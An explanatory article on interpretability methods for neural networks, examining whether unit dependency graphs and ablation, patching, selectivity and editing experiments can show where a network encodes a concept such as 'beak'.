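As of December 2026, nobody seems to have trained several copies of a convolutional network from different random starting points, built dependency graphs for all of them with one of these methods, and measured the overlap. Researchers have mostly compared what the units in different networks respond to. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that Li and colleagues found many units highly correlated with units in retrained versions of the same network. It also notes that the researchers who studied InceptionV1's circuits by hand found some families of units in several vision networks, apparently with the same circuits behind them. This is encouraging, but it covers only families that those researchers already understood well.

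Other comparisons find shared structure without tracing links. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compared the main directions of variation in the weights of VGG networks trained from different random starts, and found some similarity between networks trained on real labels. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained models and scored each dimension of their representations by how widely other models share it. The average score was 0.196, compared with 0.031 for dimensions taken directly from image pixels. Shared representations don't guarantee the same graph, however, because two networks can both represent beaks but build that representation from different units in earlier layers.

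Evidence is mixed on whether different language models develop the same circuits. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes specialised components that appear consistently in models of different sizes. It also cites two models that learned the same kind of arithmetic from different random starts but developed qualitatively different circuits.

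Comparing graphs from retrained copies of a network is harder than comparing graphs from different images, because the same unit number can refer to different features in different copies. Unit 56 might detect beaks in one copy, while unit 301 detects them in another. Researchers would first have to pair the units whose activations on the same photographs are most similar, then check whether the links between paired units also match. Some units may have no single counterpart, because one network may use three units to represent what another represents with one. Graphs of groups of units, or of directions in activation space, might then be easier to match than graphs of single units.

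## Does the graph show where a concept is encoded?

A graph for "beak" might contain one unit in an early layer and two in the next. The claim that the network encodes beaks in those three units can mean four different things.

| What "encoded here" can mean | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Researchers can read from these units whether a photograph shows a beak | Predict it from their activations alone, on new photographs |
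| The network uses these units to recognise beaks | Change their activations and see whether the response to beaks changes |
| The network uses only these units for beaks | Remove them and see whether any response is left, then keep only them and see whether any is lost |
| These units serve nothing else | Remove them and see whether responses to eyes, feathers and wheels stay the same |

Reading a concept from some units reveals little about how the network works. A program can read "red" from the three colour values of a pixel before the network has computed anything. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels named no objects, but unit 150 in the last convolutional layer responds to aeroplanes. A threshold on this unit separated ImageNet's aeroplanes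 from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise airfields.

Showing that the network uses only certain units requires both a necessity test and a sufficiency test, because a circuit can pass one and fail the other.

### Units that cover for each other

Redundant units can make even the claim of use hard to test. Take an upper unit with the activation

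b = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

and let a₁ = a₂ = 1. The sum is 2, so the cap holds b at 1. Zeroing a₁ leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so nothing changes, and the same is true of a₂. The gradient is also zero, because a small change in either activation leaves the sum above 1. But zeroing both brings b to 0. A graph based on gradients, or on ablating one unit at a time, would leave out both of the units that produce b.

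A network can compute this function with one ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used this example to criticise both measures in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with a reference value, such as zero. When both units go from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input falls by 2, but its output falls by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore multiplies each unit's change by 1/2, giving each a contribution of 0.5.

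Integrated gradients give the same scores. As both activations grow from 0 to 1, b rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so each unit gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Both units are in the graph because of these scores, but the scores don't show that either one alone would be enough. In the table, all three functions give b = 1 when both units are at 1.

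| How b depends on the units | Drop when a₁ is zero | Drop when both are zero | Integrated gradients, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half: (a₁ + a₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed: ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove the units both separately and together.

Even without redundancy, the gradient fails when an output levels off, or saturates. Ablation gets that case right, but redundancy defeats both methods.

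Real classifiers do saturate. In an experiment that scaled images up from zero brightness, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found that, for most images, the output of an Inception network had levelled off by the time the pixels reached a fifth of their original values. The intermediate layers saturated too. This shows that small gradients are common at normal brightness, but not how often two units back each other up.

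Testing every pair of units in a layer of 512 would take 130,816 runs per image, and testing every group of three would take about 22 million. Researchers therefore usually remove units one after another, in order of importance, without putting any back. This finds a redundant pair only if both units rank near the top, but a ranking based on single ablations would put them near the bottom.

### What should replace an activation?

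Zeroing can also make a unit look more important than it is. Suppose a₁ responds to feathers, a₂ responds to beaks, and a₁ is at least as active as a₂ on every photograph. A third unit, c = ReLU(a₂ − a₁), is then 0 on every photograph. On a photograph where a₁ and a₂ are both 1, zeroing a₁ makes c = 1. If c has a negative weight on the bird logit, the logit drops. The drop comes from c, which has no part in the network's ordinary decisions, so it doesn't show that the network uses feathers to recognise birds.

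Replacing a₁ with its average doesn't solve the problem. If the average is 0.2, c still rises to 0.8.

Replacing a unit's output with its average can do more damage than replacing it with zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell significantly faster when they used averages. ReLU may explain this, because it sets negative values to zero. If a unit outputs 5 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5. Fixing the unit at 0.5 changes its output on every image, while fixing it at zero changes its output on only a tenth of them.

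Language models can show the opposite pattern. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to perform well when zeros replaced the outputs of the other components. In a transformer, zero may be an unusual value for a component to add to the residual stream.

A third choice is patching, which uses the activation from another image. The result then depends on which image is used. If it shows another bird, a bird unit's activation barely changes, so the unit seems unimportant. If it shows a car on a road, the result reflects every difference between the two photographs, including the background. Żukowska and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using copies of the original image that lack only the object.

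Patching can combine values from real inputs into an activation that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with two units whose joint activations for a class fill a circle of radius r. If one image lies at the right edge of the circle and another at the top, taking the first unit's value from the first image and the second unit's value from the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, 41% farther out than the circle's edge. Grant and colleagues also tested three popular kinds of intervention on transformers, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones.

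They consider the difference harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and harmful if it activates a dormant route, as when zeroing a₁ activates c. Patching a₁ and a₂ together from the same photograph would keep c inactive.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another option: replacing the activation with a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. No single replacement suits every question, so a conclusion is safer if it holds under several replacements.

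### Does removing one unit matter?

Researchers disagreed in 2018 about whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's preference with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on birds and 1 on everything else scores 3/5, or 0.6.

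Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time and measured the effect on the test loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the effect had almost no correlation with selectivity (0.095). In the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units mattered no more than others. They warned that methods based on highly selective units could be misleading.

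Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that an average over all classes hides large effects on a few. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points.

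More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates such losses, since some classes will do badly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random, so that each new direction mixed many units, and removed these directions instead. The largest losses were smaller, which suggests that units are more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of them.

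Selectivity is still a poor guide to which units matter. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about −0.22 between selectivity and the largest loss, with losses counted as negative numbers. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

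Redundancy may explain part of the disagreement. Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that redundancy can make the results of removing single units misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues also found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but found a mild benefit when they removed many.

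Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The networks didn't need to learn selective units, and in some cases performed better without them. But a network that has learned an aeroplane unit may still depend on it.

Training also affects how widely a network spreads information. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet while randomly switching off half the units in the last convolutional layer at each step. Accuracy was 2% lower, but for every unit, the largest drop in any class's accuracy when that unit was removed became much smaller. A graph of single units would probably describe the retrained network less well than it describes the original.

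### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues removed units together and tested the effect on images that had not been used to choose the units. The task was to tell one class of scene from all the others, with chance accuracy at 50%. The table shows the results for "ski resort" in VGG16's last convolutional layer, which has 512 units.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
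|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over chance. Results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

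So 4% of a layer's units can be both necessary and largely sufficient for a class, but they may also serve other classes. An average loss of 0.7 points over 365 classes could include a loss of 25 points in each of ten classes that also involve snow or mountains. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched recognisable concepts were important for many classes. The experiment also locates evidence for ski resorts and doesn't establish that the snow unit is the only unit for snow.

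Results on a single class can look much better. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, removed 96% of the units in the same layer of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, starting with those least important for one class, hognose snakes. Accuracy on that class rose from 0.58 to 0.92. As with the class subnetworks of Hu and colleagues, the network may simply have classified more images as hognose snakes.

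When Zhao and Zhang ablated the most important units first, removing 17 cut accuracy to 0.09. As they removed more, the loss peaked at 8.53, above the 7.26 they measured with the whole layer set to zero. They find it counterintuitive that ablating part of a layer can be worse than ablating all of it. A likely reason is that the remaining units still supported other classes, which made the network assign high probability to wrong classes. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, close to the value for the fully ablated layer.

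Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (*Linking in Style*, 2024) examined all 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They changed one unit at a time and used an image generator to show the effect. A few units changed a single feature, such as a dog's ears or legs, while others changed several. Some units shifted the probability of a class by more than 0.15 on average, but no single unit did so for border collies. These probabilities came from running the generated images through the classifier, so they also depend on how well the generator translated each change into an image.

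### Combining units with Net2Vec

If no single unit represents a concept well, a combination may. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the two for 1,189 concepts, using a collection of more than 60,000 labelled images. In one task, they had to mark the pixels that show a concept, such as a dog. They gave each unit in a layer a weight and calculated, for every position,

M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · on(k))

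Here on(k) is 1 if unit k's activation exceeds a high threshold at that position and 0 otherwise, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position counts as "dog" if M is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is positive. If units for fur, snouts and leaves have weights of 1, 2 and −4, fur and a snout give a sum of 3, but adding leaves lowers it to −1.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a weighted combination of units marked a concept's pixels at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of the concepts. In a second task, deciding whether an image contains a concept, the figure was 88.1%. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a single unit is itself a combination with all other weights set to zero. Combinations did worse mainly when there were too few examples to learn good weights. In the second task, 103 of the 133 concepts on which they did worse appeared in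 at most 20 training images.

A graph with five units per layer would omit much of the available information about many concepts, because using more units improves performance. For marking the pixels that belong to a concept, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For recognising whether a concept is present, 15 units were nearly enough for scenes, and most other kinds of concept needed up to 50.

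A single unit can also respond to several concepts. One unit in the last layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task.

These results concern what researchers can read from the units. The weights for "sheep" might rely on a grass unit that the network never uses to recognise sheep. Fong and Vedaldi don't remove the combinations to see whether the network's answers change, so the network could use fewer or more units than the number that is best for reading.

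A single set of weights per concept may also be too simple. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) fits separate weights to individual images, so a concept such as "dog" can have different codes in close-ups and distant views.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If a graph shows where a network encodes a concept, it should help researchers decide what to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

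They located each fact with causal tracing. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and calculate how much of the probability returns:

(p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If the probability rises to 0.5, the result is 0.54. A high value means that those layers carry information about the fact.

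Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method, to rewrite weights in one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the method's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

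However, ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. The choice of layer may mostly distinguish the last layer from the rest. But other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, gave a similar result. Across these experiments, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

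Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model carries in others. Similarly, strengthening a unit that inhibits the bird logit could stop an image classifier from answering "bird", even if that unit had never responded to birds. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the concept was encoded where the edit was made, and the layer that does encode it may not be the best one to edit.

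Later work shows that localisation can still help to remove a behaviour, such as CLIP's response to overlaid text. Suppressing the links that Żukowska and colleagues chose worked better than suppressing random ones, but this doesn't refute Hase and colleagues, because it doesn't show that the strongest links are the best ones to edit.

A precise edit also requires parts that serve one purpose. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons were too general for one task. Removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on it only 0.7 points more than removing other tasks' circuits with one discovery method, and 5.4 points more with the other. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples that neurons recurring in at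 least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

### What a claim about location needs

Two kinds of evidence support using a graph to locate concepts. Units are more specialised than random directions, and removing a small set of them can selectively impair recognition of one class, as it did for ski resorts and for the planted concepts in CatFish. A graph also lets researchers make predictions that they could not make from a list of units. If a beak unit depends on a curve unit, silencing the curve unit should weaken both the beak unit and the final response to beaks.

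A graph includes only the units that passed its cut-off, which may be just the most prominent of those that encode a concept. It can omit backup units, the units it includes can also serve many other concepts, and different photographs may produce a different selection. On present evidence, a well-tested graph can show that the network uses certain units for a concept on certain kinds of image, but there is rarely enough support for claiming that it uses no others or that those units do nothing else.

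Someone who wants to make those claims about beaks could test them as follows:

1. Choose the units on one set of photographs and run every test on another. For each test photograph, make a copy without the beak, and measure how much the network's output differs between the two.
2. Remove the chosen units together as well as separately. If the network still responds to beaks, it has another route.
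3. Remove random sets of the same size from the same layers, made up of units that are about as active on the photographs.
4. Measure the response to other concepts, such as eyes, feathers and wheels. Then remove the units for those concepts and measure the response to beaks.
5. Keep only the chosen units, and include images without beaks, so that a circuit that always answers "beak" fails.
6. Repeat the tests with a different replacement value.

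Li and Subramani express the comparison with random sets as

necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without circuit) / intact accuracy

If a network distinguishes photographs with beaks from those without at 80% accuracy, and this falls to 76% when a random set of units is removed and to 50% when the beak circuit is removed, the circuit's necessity is (76 − 50)/80, or about 0.33. The comparison with other concepts subtracts the average loss from removing their circuits from the loss caused by removing the concept's own. If removing the beak circuit lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing the eye, feather and wheel circuits lowers it by 27 points on average, the difference is only 3 points. The beak circuit would then pass the test against random units, but there would be little evidence that it is specific to beaks.
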